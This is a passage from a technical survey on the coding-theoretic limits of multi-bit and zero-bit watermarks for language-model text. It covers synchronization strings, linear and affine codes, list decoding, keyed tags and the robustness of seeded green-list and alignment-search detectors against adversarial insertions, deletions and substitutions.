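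Haeupler and Shahrasbi (2017), in *Synchronization Strings*, replaced the numbers with labels from an alphabet whose size does not depend on n. Labels then have to repeat, but they repeat so irregularly that the decoder can still work out nearly all the positions. A later survey by Haeupler and Shahrasbi contains a short version of the proof. It uses a label string S with the property that no two identical subsequences of S have length εn or more, unless they use the same position of S at some step. A string with this property is called ε-self-matching, and a random string over somewhat more than e²/ε² labels almost always has it. Encoding and decoding then work as follows:

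1. The encoder protects the message with an ordinary code for substitutions and blanks.
2. It attaches the first label of S to the first symbol of the codeword, the second label to the second symbol, and so on. Each pair of symbol and label counts as one symbol of the new code.
3. The decoder finds a longest common subsequence of S and the labels it has received, and gives each matched symbol the corresponding position in S.
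4. It sets those symbols aside and repeats the search with the rest, for 1/√ε rounds in all.
5. If exactly one received symbol claims a position, the decoder puts it there. It leaves all other positions blank.
6. The decoder of the ordinary code corrects what is still wrong.

The decoder makes at most √ε · n wrong guesses over its 1/√ε rounds. If it assigns an original symbol to the wrong position, S must have the same label at the assigned and correct positions. More than εn such mistakes in one round would form two long identical subsequences of S that never use the same position at the same step, and S contains no such pair. If m original symbols still have no position at the end, every round must have matched at least m symbols. The decoder received at most 2n symbols in total, so m is at most 2√ε · n.

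Each of the editor's errors causes one unit of damage, as with plain numbering, and the decoder's mistakes add at most 12√ε · n units. Over large alphabets, some ordinary codes of rate R can correct almost (1 − R)n units of damage. The labels take up a negligible share of each symbol if the message alphabet is large enough. The combined code can therefore come as close as we like to the rate 1 − p, for every p below 1, and it decodes in time of order n².

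This success depends on a very large alphabet. Haeupler and Shahrasbi's survey shows that any code within ε of the Singleton bound needs an alphabet whose size grows exponentially with 1/ε, because an editor can delete every occurrence of the rarest symbols. With four symbols, the rarest fills at most a quarter of the positions. Deleting it leaves a string over three symbols, so each remaining symbol can carry only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits instead of 2, or about 0.79 as much. The rate is therefore at most 0.75 · 0.79 ≈ 0.59, compared with the Singleton bound of 0.75.

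The constants in the proof are also poorly suited to text. To keep the term 12√ε at 0.1, ε has to be about 0.00007, and a random label string then needs about 1.5 billion different labels, far more than a language model has tokens in its vocabulary. Numbering the tokens of a 300-token text in order takes only 300 labels, but every token would still have to encode its position as well as a piece of the message.

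A synchronization string in the strict sense can be built from only three labels, even though it must meet a stronger condition than self-matching. Any two neighbouring stretches must be more than (1 − ε) times their combined length apart, counted in insertions and deletions. Two labels are too few, since every binary string of four or more symbols repeats some block immediately, like 00 or 0101, and the two copies are at distance zero. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Synchronization Strings over the Optimal Alphabet* that three labels are enough at every length, where the previous record was four. But the distance they guarantee is only 1/216 of the combined length. Smaller values of ε need more labels, because any 1/ε consecutive labels must all be different (*Synchronization Strings*, 2018).

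A watermark with two classes of token therefore has no room for such labels. Using three labels and a binary message symbol at each position would require six classes.

### The penalty for linear codes

In a linear code, such as a Reed–Solomon, LDPC or polar code, the encoder multiplies the message by a fixed matrix, so the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. A watermark designer who uses an existing code will almost certainly get a linear one, and linear codes can't correct deletions as well as the best nonlinear codes.

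A linear code that corrects even one deletion has rate at most 1/2. Suppose that a code has length n and k message symbols, with k above n/2. Removing the first symbol of every codeword gives one linear space of strings of length n − 1, and removing the last symbol gives another. Both have dimension k, or else a single deletion would make two codewords identical and the code would fail. The two spaces must then overlap in at least 2k − (n − 1) dimensions, which is 2 or more. Constant strings, which repeat one symbol throughout, fill only one dimension, so the overlap contains a string w that is not constant. The code therefore has one codeword that ends in w and another that begins with w. These codewords differ, since they could be equal only if w were constant, but one deletion can turn either into w, so the code cannot correct that deletion.

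Cheng, Guruswami and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Linear and Affine Codes for Correcting Insertions/Deletions*, extended this limit to larger numbers of errors. If a linear code corrects pn deletions, we can drop the first pn − 1 symbols of every codeword and still have a linear code that corrects one deletion. The shorter code has length n − pn + 1 and at most half as many message symbols. The rate of the original code is therefore at most

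(1 − p)/2 + 1/(2n).

Under the half-Singleton bound, the code corrects at most n − 2k + 1 insertions and deletions. For a fixed alphabet, Cheng, Guruswami and colleagues also prove a half-Plotkin bound of (1 − qp/(q − 1))/2 for long codewords.

*Improved Constructions of Linear Codes for Insertions and Deletions* (2025) shows that the same bound holds for codes with a weaker form of linearity, which are linear only over a smaller field. An example is a code with four symbols in which codewords add bit by bit. Verma, Hollanti and Tajeddine prove in *A Generalized Half-Singleton Bound for List Decoding of Insertion/Deletion Errors* (2026) that the limit rises to (1 − p) · L/(L + 1) when the decoder may return up to L candidates.

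A fixed offset also removes the penalty. An affine code adds the same string b to every codeword of a linear code. This doesn't change how many substitutions the code can correct, because b cancels out when a decoder compares two codewords position by position. After a shift, b no longer cancels, so the two codewords that contained w need not collide. Cheng, Guruswami and colleagues construct binary affine codes with rates arbitrarily close to 1 that correct a constant fraction of insertions and deletions. A keyed watermark that adds a random string derived from the key to each codeword, to make it look random, has an affine code for every key, so the half-Singleton bound does not apply to it.

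Linearity reduces error tolerance only modestly at the low code rates of actual watermarks. For a code rate of 0.08, as with 24 bits in 300 binary symbols, the Plotkin bound allows a fraction of errors up to 46%, and the half-Plotkin bound for linear codes allows up to 42%. At least one of the random linear codes that Cheng, Guruswami and colleagues analyse is guaranteed to carry this payload through 23 insertions and deletions, compared with 30 for the greedy code. Linearity would matter much more for a scheme that used half of its symbols for payload.

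### How many classes of token does the scheme distinguish?

All of these limits depend on q, and improve as it grows:

| Token classes, q | Ceiling on deletions, 1 − 1/q | Best known codes, 1 − 2/(q + √q) | Ceiling if every edit replaces a token | Plotkin bound on the rate at 20% errors | The same for linear codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 41.4% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 75% | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0.73 | 0.37 |
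| 50,000 | 99.998% | 99.996% | 49.999% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The theorem of Guruswami and colleagues lowers the ceilings on deletions slightly, to 1 − (1 + 2δ₀)/q, but the difference is far too small to show in the table. The ceilings for replaced tokens are half those for deletions because a replacement counts as two errors. If replacements are the only edits, their ceilings are the exact thresholds, and ordinary codes come arbitrarily close to them.

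The row that applies to a watermark depends on how many classes its decoder distinguishes, so the last row doesn't apply to language models just because their vocabularies are about that size. *CORE-BREW* has two classes, so "river" and "old" may both stand for 0, and the decoder treats them as the same symbol. A two-class scheme belongs in the first row even if the model has a million tokens. *RMCW* belongs in the row that matches its number of bins.

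Grouping tokens into larger symbols does not raise the maximum fraction of edits a watermark can survive. Ten binary tokens form a block with 1,024 possible values, but the editor can still delete single tokens, and the majority argument applies to the tokens however the code uses the blocks.

The classes may also depend on the context. If the preceding token determines how the scheme splits the vocabulary, deleting one token can change the class of the next. The decoder then has to correct a deletion and a substitution, which together count as three errors, so an editor can reach the ceiling with a third as many deletions.

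More classes would give a watermark more room for a payload, but they leave the model less choice of words. With two classes, a model that would otherwise write "big" can often find an acceptable word in either class. With 50,000 classes of one token each, the codeword would determine the whole text. As the number of classes q increases, the required class is more likely to contain no suitable word. The model then departs from the codeword more often, which uses up part of the error budget.

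## How much does a secret key raise the limit?

If an editor can read the codeword and knows everything the decoder knows, binary codes stop carrying a useful payload once the editor deletes somewhere between 41.4% and 50% of the bits. An editor of watermarked text sees the words but usually doesn't have the key, so the edits are less well placed and a code can survive more of them.

### What the editor knows

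| What the editor knows | Zero-rate threshold for deletions, binary codes |
|---|---|
| The code, the codeword and any key | between 41.4% and just under 50% |
| The code, and the codeword only up to the current symbol | between 41.4% and just under 50% |
| The code and the codeword, but not a key that encoder and decoder share | 50% |
| The code, but nothing about the codeword | 100% |

In Guruswami and Li's online model, the editor must decide whether to delete each symbol before seeing the next, as when a program filters a chatbot's answer while it streams. This restriction hardly helps the code. If p₀ is the threshold for an editor with full knowledge, an online editor who can delete more than a fraction 1/(3 − 2p₀) of the symbols can make the decoder fail on a constant share of the codewords. This fraction is below one half because p₀ is, and it is about 46% if p₀ is √2 − 1. The proof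 covers codes with one fixed codeword per message, so an encoder that chooses randomly among several might do better.

Guruswami and Li also studied an editor who can delete any positions but must choose them before he sees the codeword. Positive-rate codes exist for every fraction of deletions below 100% in this setting. The majority attack no longer works because he can't tell the 0s from the 1s, so he can't remove only the rarer symbol. He could still choose the deletions that merge the two most similar codewords and hope that the encoder sends one of them, so the guarantee covers almost all codewords rather than every one. To protect every message, the encoder gives each message many codewords and picks one at random. The decoder doesn't need to know which one, so this requires no shared key. The result proves only that such codes exist, and their rate at high deletion fractions is far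 below what is possible against random deletions.

Papers use the word "oblivious" differently. Guruswami and Li use it for an editor who has not seen the codeword. Huang and colleagues define an edit channel as any map from strings to strings that makes a limited number of edits, and *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) has a similar definition. Such a map can respond to the codeword, for example by deleting its rarer symbol, yet Huang and colleagues call all their channels oblivious and describe the errors as independent of both keys and codewords. *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling for Fixed-Alphabet Multi-Bit Pseudorandom Codes* calls an editor "key-independent" if it ignores the key but may inspect the codeword, and "oblivious" if it uses neither. For binary codes with a payload, a key-independent editor can always defeat the code with 50% deletions,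 while an oblivious editor may fail even with 99%.

An editor of watermarked text often falls between these two cases. He sees the tokens but can't read the codeword from them if the key determines which tokens stand for 0 and which for 1. If the scheme uses one split of the vocabulary throughout, he still knows that every "the" stands for the same symbol. He could send the decoder a constant string by deleting every other word, but that would remove nearly the whole text. The rest of this section mostly makes the cautious assumption that he can read the symbols and lacks only the key.

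### Returning a short list

A decoder that has to name one message fails when two codewords fit the received text equally well. A list decoder may return up to L candidates and succeeds if the correct message is among them. For binary codes, list decoding can work until the editor can delete half of the symbols, at which point the majority attack leaves far too many candidates. Guruswami and colleagues give the zero-rate threshold for list decoding from deletions as exactly 1 − 1/q, which is 50% for binary codes. Every large binary code has two codewords that fewer than n/2 deletions can reduce to the same string, but a good code has no large group of codewords that can all be reduced to the same string this way.

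With random codes, a decoder can tolerate more deletions if it may return more candidates. Two random binary strings share a subsequence of about four-fifths of their length, so a decoder that must return a single answer fails at about 20% deletions. *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling* cites a proof that the longest subsequence shared by m random strings of length n shrinks towards n/2 as m grows, exceeding n/2 by an amount of order n/√m.

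A counting argument gives the achievable rate. Suppose the editor deletes a fraction d of the symbols. Of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, about 2^(H(d)n) contain the received string as a subsequence, where H is the binary entropy function. A random code with 2^(Rn) codewords has on average 2^((R − 1 + H(d))n) codewords among these strings. If R is below 1 − H(d), this average is far less than one, and with high probability every received string has at most a constant number of candidate codewords.

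### Insertions do less harm than deletions

A code with a single answer survives as many insertions as deletions, but with list decoding it can survive more insertions. Guruswami, Haeupler and Shahrasbi (2019), in *Optimally Resilient Codes for List-Decoding from Insertions and Deletions*, found exactly which combinations a binary code can handle. If the editor inserts *a*n symbols and deletes *d*n, short lists and a positive rate are possible when

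*a* + 2*d* < 1,

and impossible otherwise.

An editor who reaches this limit can erase almost all the information. He deletes the less common bit from the first 2*d*n symbols, which leaves *d*n copies of the other bit. He then inserts the opposite bit next to each of the remaining (1 − 2*d*)n symbols, turning each into the pair 01. The decoder receives a block of equal bits followed by 010101…, so the only information left is which bit fills the block.

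Deletions alone can therefore reach 50%, and insertions alone 100%. If the editor makes equal numbers of both, the limit is a third of n for each, compared with less than a quarter for a decoder that returns one answer and has no key. If the editor only replaces symbols in place, list decoding works up to 50% replaced symbols, compared with 25% for decoding to a single answer.

With more classes of token, the editor has more ways to attack. He can delete all but the *j* most frequent symbols, which removes at most a fraction (q − *j*)/q of the text. He then inserts *j* − 1 symbols beside each one left, so that the text cycles through the *j* symbols in a fixed order. These insertions amount to a fraction *j*(*j* − 1)/q of the original length. Guruswami, Haeupler and Shahrasbi proved that these attacks, used alone or on different parts of the text, set the exact limit on what a code can survive.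 With four classes, a code can survive any fraction of deletions below 75%, or almost 50% deletions together with almost 50% insertions.

Their codes again use inner words that alternate between 0 and 1 at very different speeds. The decoder compares overlapping stretches of the received text with these words and lists every plausible candidate. An outer code that tolerates a huge number of insertions then treats the wrong candidates as inserted symbols. Decoding takes polynomial time, but the rate is far too small for any real text. At 10% below the limit, the guaranteed rate is e^(−N), where N is at least in the tens of billions.

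### The best rate with a short list

Con, Doron and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Insertion List-Decoding Capacity*, determined the highest rate at which a binary code can keep its lists short when the editor only inserts symbols. For a fraction *a* of insertions, it is exactly

(1 + *a*) · (1 − H(*a*/(1 + *a*))).

This limit equals the packing limit on codes with a single answer. Above this rate, the strings that insertions can produce, counted once for each codeword that can produce them, outnumber all strings of that length by an exponentially large factor, so some string must have an exponentially long list of candidates. Con and colleagues showed that codes with constant list size reach the limit. Codes with a single answer fall short of it at 50% insertions, where their rate is zero but the limit is 0.12. They also fall short when the fraction of errors is small, because a code with a single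 answer that survives insertions must also survive the same number of deletions, and deletions allow only a lower rate even with short lists.

By inserting bits, an editor can turn too many codewords of an ordinary random code into the same string, 010101…. Matching a codeword to that string, in order, takes one symbol for each bit that differs from the previous bit and two for each bit that repeats it. A random codeword needs 1.5 symbols per bit on average, so an alternating string of length 1.5*n* contains about half of all codewords of length *n*. Con and colleagues chose codewords in which each bit repeats the previous one with probability (1 + *a*)/2, where *a* > 0. These have longer runs, so they fit into the alternating string less often. At 50% insertions, the new codes have a rate of 0.12, while ordinary random codes have a rate of zero.

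The same change does not help against deletions. If the bits repeat more often, too many codewords contain a long string of zeros, and if they repeat less often, too many contain a long alternating string. For deletions, 1 − H(*d*) remains the best known rate. Con and colleagues proved two new upper bounds. For *d* below 1/20, the rate with short lists is at most

1 − *d* − (g − *d*) · H(*d*/(g − *d*)), where g = 1/2 − √(H(*d*) · ln 2 / 2).

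The proof uses the fact that most codewords in a high-rate code have at least gn runs. Deleting symbols from a word with many runs can produce many different results, so some result must come from a large number of codewords.

Their other bound is the capacity of the binary deletion channel, the best rate when each symbol disappears independently with probability *d*. If a code with short lists had a higher rate, a decoder could pick a random candidate from the list and be right fairly often. But above capacity, every decoder's chance of success is exponentially small. GPT-6 proved the version of this fact needed here by combining two results from the 1970s. At 1% deletions, the capacity bound is about 0.922, the formula with g gives 0.926, and 1 − H(*d*) is 0.919. The formula with g is stricter than the capacity bound only for much smaller *d*.

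| Errors, as a share of n | Best rate with one answer, no key | Best rate with a short list, insertions only | Best rate with a short list, deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.76 | at least 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.06 to 0.62 | 0.62 | at least 0.53 |
| 20% | at most 0.42 | 0.42 | at least 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

Real editors mix insertions and deletions, and for mixtures the best rate is still unknown.

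### A keyed tag picks out the right candidate

When a decoder returns a list of user identifiers and only one is right, a short secret key lets it pick out the right one. Michael Langberg introduced codes with such a key in *Private codes or Succinct random codes that are (almost) perfect* (2004), and Smith (2006) gave a simpler construction in *Scrambling Adversarial Errors Using Few Random Bits*. The encoder computes a tag from the message and the key and attaches it to the message. The decoder then discards every candidate whose tag is wrong.

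For a message of m bits and a tag of s bits, the scheme works as follows:

1. The encoder and decoder share two random numbers u and v of s bits each.
2. The encoder treats the message bits as the coefficients of a polynomial x with no constant term. It computes the tag x(u) + v, with arithmetic in a finite field of 2ˢ elements.
3. It encodes the message and the tag together with a list-decodable code.
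4. The decoder computes the list of candidates and recalculates each tag. It returns a message only if exactly one candidate has the correct tag.

The correct message is always on the list if the number of edits stays within the code's limit. A false candidate x′ with tag t′ passes the check only if x′(u) − x(u) equals the difference between t′ and the true tag. The random number v masks the true tag, so even an editor who reads it learns nothing about u. Two different polynomials of degree at most m can differ by a given amount for at most m of the 2ˢ possible values of u. Each false candidate therefore passes with probability at most m/2ˢ, however cleverly the editor chose his changes. There are at most L − 1 of them, so the probability of failure stays below e if

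s = log₂(mL/e), rounded up.

The method adds s bits to the text and uses a secret key of 2s bits. Smith proved the result for flipped bits, but the proof depends only on the length of the list, so it also holds for insertions and deletions.

For the same 24-bit identifier, with a list of up to 16 candidates and a failure probability of at most one in a million, mL/e is 384 million, so the tag needs 29 bits and the key 58. The tag is longer than this short identifier, and with both, the text has to carry 53 bits instead of 24. This raises the rate over 300 binary symbols from 0.08 to about 0.18.

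Even with the extra bits, using a key raises the number of edits the watermark can survive. A count over random codes shows that some code with 2⁵³ codewords of 300 symbols leaves at most 16 candidates after any 70 deletions, or after any mixture of 45 insertions and deletions. Without a key, the greedy procedure guaranteed recovery of the 24-bit identifier only after up to 30 insertions and deletions. The comparable figure with a key is 45, which raises the limit from 15 replaced tokens to 22. As with the greedy code, the count does not provide a practical way to find the code or decode it.

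The tag's length grows only like the logarithm of the message length, so in long texts it takes up a negligible share of the codeword. A keyed code can therefore match the rates and thresholds of list decoding and still return a single message. The threshold for binary deletions rises to exactly 50%. This is a small gain if the true threshold without a key is near 50%, and a larger one if it is √2 − 1 (about 41%). For symbols replaced in place, the threshold doubles from 25% to 50%. No key can raise these limits further against an editor who can read the symbols, because he can delete the rarer symbol without knowing the key.

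Before Langberg's work, a standard way to use a secret key was to scramble the codeword's positions with a shared random permutation, so that even deliberately placed errors land at random. This takes about 2,040 key bits for 300 positions. Langberg showed that a key length proportional to log n, where n is the length of the codeword, is enough to match the rates for random bit flips, and that no code can match them with fewer bits, up to a constant factor. Smith's version needs 4 log₂ n + 2 log₂(1/e) bits if the list may have n entries, where e is the failure probability. That is about 73 bits for 300 symbols and a failure probability of one in a million.

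Scrambling works poorly against deletions because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a decoder that has lost synchronization can't easily undo the permutation. The tag avoids this problem because the decoder checks it only after recovering whole candidate messages.

A key can also help a decoder that reads only part of the text. *Private and Resource-Bounded Locally Decodable Codes for Insertions and Deletions* (Block and Blocki, 2021) constructs keyed codes of constant rate that let a decoder recover one message bit by reading a number of symbols that grows only like a power of log n. According to *Exponential Lower Bounds for Locally Decodable and Correctable Codes* (2021), nobody had achieved both constant rate and so few reads without shared randomness against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

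### Using the same key for many texts

The proof assumes that the encoder uses u and v for only one text. If a provider reused them, each user identifier would have the same tag, and so the same codeword, in every text. An editor with texts from two users could then compare two valid codewords and delete whatever they don't have in common, and the tag would no longer help the decoder decide between the two. If the editor could read the tags, he could also narrow u down to at most m values.

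The provider can avoid this by deriving a fresh u and v for each text from a master key and a serial number. The detector doesn't have the serial number of an edited text, so it has to check every candidate against every serial number in use. Each check gives a false candidate another chance to pass. For a billion texts, the tag needs about 30 more bits to keep the same failure probability, which is a lot for a 300-token text.

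### When the key is public or the editor can query the detector

If the detection key becomes public, the editor can compute valid tags himself, and the limits for an editor with full knowledge apply again. The 300-symbol example has only about 17 million valid codewords, and finding the longest common subsequence of two of them takes about 90,000 steps. The editor can compare his own codeword with all the others in about 1.5 trillion steps, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. He then deletes the symbols that his codeword doesn't share with the closest match. He also learns which symbol each token stands for, so he can't be treated as even partly blind.

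With a public-key pseudorandom code, the detection key stays secret, but an editor can still use the public encoding key to attack the watermark. *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling* describes the attack behind the 20.7% limit for binary codes. The editor encodes a different message with the public key, finds the longest common subsequence of the new codeword and the one in the text, and deletes everything else from the text. The same process can produce the same string from either message, so the decoder must fail at least about half the time for one of them. A tag can't expose the editor's codeword as false, because the public key produces genuine codewords.

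List decoding weakens this attack but doesn't stop it. If the decoder can return a list of L messages, the editor encodes L other messages and keeps only what all L + 1 codewords share. The limit rises towards 50% as L grows, and the remaining gap is of order 1/√L. For an editor who sees the codeword but doesn't use the public key, the exact threshold of these codes is unknown, but it lies between 20.7% and 50%.

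For substitutions, the public encoding key has a similar effect. *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling* cites a proof that a pseudorandom code with a one-bit payload withstands almost 25% substitutions even if the editor picks the message and the encoder's randomness. Ordinary codes reach the same fraction against an editor with full knowledge.

Letting the editor query a detector weakens the tag less than leaking the key does. Each query gives the editor another set of at most L candidates that might pass by luck, and a rejection rules out only a few values of u. After Q queries, the editor's chance of success is at most about Q times as high, so log₂ Q extra tag bits offset the increase, or about 20 bits for a million queries.

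Queries do more harm to a watermark that relies on hiding which symbol each token stands for. An editor could take a text near the detection threshold, change one token at a time, and see which changes make the watermark undetectable. With enough queries, he could learn the symbols and then target his deletions. Cryptographers have formally defined security against an adversary who can query the decoder. Huang and colleagues list one pseudorandom code that meets this definition, but it handles only substitutions.

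## What limits a watermark that only has to be detected?

A zero-bit watermark carries only one message, so an editor cannot make the detector output a different one. The editor can still turn the marked text into text that the detector must treat as unmarked. Soundness requires the detector to reject almost any text that someone chose without the key, which limits how many edits the watermark can survive.

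### Turning a codeword into an unrelated string

There is a proven limit on how many substitutions a watermark can survive. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, consider an editor who replaces every symbol with a random one from an alphabet of size q. About 1/q of the symbols stay the same by chance, so the editor changes only about a fraction 1 − 1/q of them. The result is a random string unrelated to the key. A sound detector must reject this string, but a detector robust to this much editing must accept it, so no detector can be both. Tolerating more false alarms hardly helps, because a detector that flags 1% of random strings will catch only about 1% of the texts edited this way.

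For a binary code, the limit is 50% of symbols replaced, the same as for a payload protected by a secret key. Francati and colleagues also construct codes that withstand independent changes to any smaller fraction of the symbols, so their limit is exact.

Insertions and deletions let the editor reach an unrelated string with fewer changes than substitutions alone. Francati and colleagues note that allowing them can only strengthen the impossibility result, but give no figure. The figure below is derived from the definitions of soundness and robustness and is not a published theorem.

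The editor picks a random binary string r of length n without using the key. The detector must reject r under almost every key. The editor then turns the codeword c into r with as few insertions and deletions as possible, which takes 2n − 2 · LCS(c, r) errors. If codewords look random, LCS(c, r) is about γn, where γ is again the Chvátal–Sankoff constant. Since γ lies between 0.7927 and 0.8263, the editor needs between 0.35n and 0.42n insdel errors. *Improved Lower Bounds on the Expected Length of Longest Common Subsequences* (Heineman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) lists simulations that put γ near 0.812, which gives about 0.38n errors, split into 0.19n deletions and 0.19n insertions.

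The ten-symbol codeword from the first section, 0101011010, shows how insertions and deletions can save edits. It agrees with the unrelated string 1100101110 in only five positions, so an editor who can only substitute needs five changes to turn one into the other. But both strings contain 10101110 as a subsequence, so two deletions reduce the codeword to this shorter string and two insertions then produce the target. These edits count as four insdel errors, while the five substitutions would count as ten.

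The LCS of two random strings is rarely far from its average length. *Longest common subsequences in binary sequences* (2013) bounds the probability that it differs from its mean by more than λ√n by 2e^(−λ²/8). This deviation becomes a negligible share of the length as n grows. For 300 symbols, the ceiling is roughly 104 to 124 errors, or slightly more, because the average LCS of short random strings is a little less than γn.

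An editor can do slightly better than this by choosing a random target somewhat shorter than the codeword. Shortening the target by one symbol shortens the common subsequence by only γ/2, or about 0.41 symbols on average, which lowers the total number of errors by about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

### What random-looking codewords cost

The ceiling of 0.42n depends on the codewords looking random. The structured codes from the previous section, combined with a keyed tag, survive a fraction *a* of insertions and *d* of deletions whenever *a* + 2*d* is below 1. They are also sound, because a string chosen without the key passes the tag check only by chance. With equal numbers of insertions and deletions, they tolerate almost 0.67n errors in total.

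No zero-bit watermark can go beyond *a* + 2*d* = 1, because at that point the attack from the previous section turns any binary codeword into one of two fixed strings, and a sound detector must reject both. A scheme whose codewords look random therefore loses at least a third of the tolerance for an equal mixture, but an outsider learns nothing from its symbols.

With deletions alone, the majority argument limits every code to a deletion fraction of 1 − 1/q, because a sound detector must reject the n/q equal symbols that remain. If the codewords look random, no other target string chosen in advance is easier to reach. Finding each symbol of the target uses up q symbols of the codeword on average, so a typical codeword contains a given string as a subsequence only if the string's length is at most about n/q.

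Both ceilings rise with the number of token classes:

| Token classes, q | Deletions only | Insdel errors that reach a random string of equal length, as a share of n | Edits that suffice for this, if a substitution counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 35% to 42% | 32% |
| 4 | 75% | 58% to 77% | 57% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% to 116% | 79% |
| 50,000 | 99.998% | about 198% | 99.998% |

The ranges come from proven bounds on the LCS of random strings over each alphabet. For four and ten classes, Rosenfeld computed or collected the bounds in *Upper bounds on the average edit distance between two random strings* (2024), which also gives the first three figures in the last column. For large alphabets, the LCS is about 2n/√q long. *Polylogarithmic Approximation for Edit Distance and the Asymmetric Query Complexity* (2010) contains a short proof that it almost never reaches 5n/√q, which is 2.2%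 of the length for 50,000 classes.

With two classes, an attack that mixes insertions and deletions takes fewer errors than one that only deletes. With ten classes, deleting 90% of the symbols takes fewer errors than turning the text into a random string of equal length.

These attacks ignore meaning, so they would make the text unreadable long before the editor reached the ceiling. For images, however, Francati and colleagues found that cropping and resizing a picture flipped about half of the hidden bits in one watermark and erased it, while the picture looked the same. Most text detectors fail well below the ceiling because they can't match the surviving tokens to the right part of the key.

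### Seeds that come from the preceding tokens

A watermark can avoid the alignment problem by computing the key material for each token from the text itself, as the green-list scheme does with its one-token seed. More generally, a program hashes the preceding h tokens with the key to choose which tokens the model should favour next. The detector repeats this calculation on the text it receives. After an insertion or deletion, the calculation is correct again after h unedited tokens in a row, however far the text has shifted.

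The drawback is that each score now depends on h + 1 consecutive tokens, the scored token and the h before it. Replacing one token spoils its own score and the next h. Replacing or deleting every (h + 1)th token leaves no intact run of h + 1 tokens, which destroys the whole signal. In the worst case, the watermark therefore survives only if fewer than 1/(h + 1) of the tokens are replaced or deleted. For insertions, the limit is 1/h of the original token count, because inserting one token after every h original ones is enough to destroy the signal.

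*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) gives the tolerance as 1/h for all edits, a figure that leaves out the edited token's own score. The editor needs only the value of h for this attack, not the key.

Random edits do less damage because some of them fall close together. If each token is replaced independently with probability p, a score survives with probability (1 − p)^(h+1).

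| Tokens in the seed, h | Replaced tokens that can spoil every score | Scores intact after 5% random replacements | After 10% | After 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 81% | 56% |
| 4 | 20% | 77% | 59% | 24% |
| 5 | 17% | 74% | 53% | 18% |

A longer text can make up for lost scores. In the green-list test, spoiled tokens are green half the time, so if only a share s of the scores is intact, the expected value of z falls to s times its original value. Because z grows with the square root of the length, the text has to be 1/s² times as long to reach the same z. If a quarter of the tokens are replaced at random, the text has to be about 18 times as long with h = 4 and about three times as long with h = 1.

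Human edits tend to cluster, as Li and colleagues point out, and this helps the detector. With h = 5, replacing ten scattered tokens can spoil 60 scores, but rewriting ten adjacent tokens spoils only 15.

Designers still choose longer seeds because short ones bias the text more noticeably. If the seed is one token, the same preceding token always favours the same next tokens, which makes certain pairs unusually common. Kuditipudi and colleagues observed excessive repetition of some tokens in text from schemes of this type. They note that longer seeds make the bias harder to notice but the watermark less robust.

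### One list for the whole text

Setting h to zero gives every position the same green list, so the detector has nothing to align and each replaced token spoils only its own score. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proposes this scheme as Unigram-Watermark and states that it is twice as robust to edits as the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The factor of two follows from the count above, since each replacement spoils two scores when the seed is one token.

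A fixed list is much easier to discover. Suppose a word normally makes up 1% of a model's output and the watermark raises its share to 1.3%. An outsider who knows the normal share needs about 18,000 tokens of marked text for the excess to reach four standard deviations, and he can test every common word on the same sample. With a one-token seed, he has to repeat the comparison for each preceding word. For a preceding word that makes up 1% of the text, he needs about 100 times as much text. Once he has the list, he can replace green words with red synonyms and leave the rest alone.

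Repeated words also make the false positive rate higher than the usual formula predicts. With a fixed list, all occurrences of "the" are green or all are red, so they are not independent. If "the" appears 15 times in a 300-token text and no other token repeats, the standard deviation of the green count is 30% higher than the formula assumes. A score of z = 4 is then only about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The detector can correct for this by counting each distinct token once, but that leaves it with fewer observations.

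### Searching for the best alignment

Kuditipudi and colleagues (2023) instead use a long list of random numbers as the key, chosen independently of the text. The model starts at a random place in the list and uses one number per token, so deleting a token pairs every later token with the wrong number. The detector therefore searches for the alignment of text and key that fits best.

To measure the fit, the program puts the vocabulary in a random order and scales each token's rank to a number between 0 and 1. The sampling method makes this number tend to be close to the random number that the model used. The basic cost d₀ of pairing a token with a random number is the difference between the two. To allow for edits, the detector may also skip a token or a random number, each time for a fixed penalty c. If y is a stretch of text and ξ a stretch of the key, the cost is

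d(y, ξ) = min { d₀(y₁, ξ₁) + d(y₂…, ξ₂…), c + d(y₂…, ξ), c + d(y, ξ₂…) }.

The first option pairs the first token with the first random number, the second skips the token, and the third skips the number. The detector computes this cost for each block of k consecutive tokens paired with each block of k consecutive random numbers from the key, and uses the lowest cost as its test statistic. Comparing this statistic with those for freshly drawn keys controls false positives for any cost function.

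For a slightly different version of the cost, Kuditipudi and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that a fresh key fits the edited text at least as well as the true one. Suppose the text has m tokens, the key has N numbers, and the editor has made fewer than εm insertions and deletions. The probability is then at most

m · N · (2k)^(k/(4c − 1)) · exp(−k · C₀² · (α − cε)² / 2),

provided that α is greater than cε. Here C₀² is about 1/144, and α is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it chose, so it is close to zero for predictable text.

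The last factor reflects the strength of the signal and shrinks exponentially with the block length k. The factor before it accounts for the many alignments in which unrelated text could match the key. It grows faster than exponentially in k unless the penalty c grows at least in proportion to log k. But the signal disappears once cε reaches α, so ε must shrink like 1/log k. The lemma therefore covers only a fraction of edits that shrinks slowly as k grows, as Golowich and Moitra also point out. For substitutions alone, a similar lemma allows any constant fraction, as long as the remaining tokens were unpredictable enough.

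At ordinary lengths, the constants make the bound useless. With blocks of 300 tokens, c would have to exceed 460, which allows less than one error per block. Even for unedited text of this length, the bound is above 1.

Kuditipudi and colleagues say their analysis is not tight, and a more careful count of alignments might remove the logarithm. If the number of skips is a fixed share of k, the number of ways to place them grows only exponentially in k, which a strong enough signal could outweigh.

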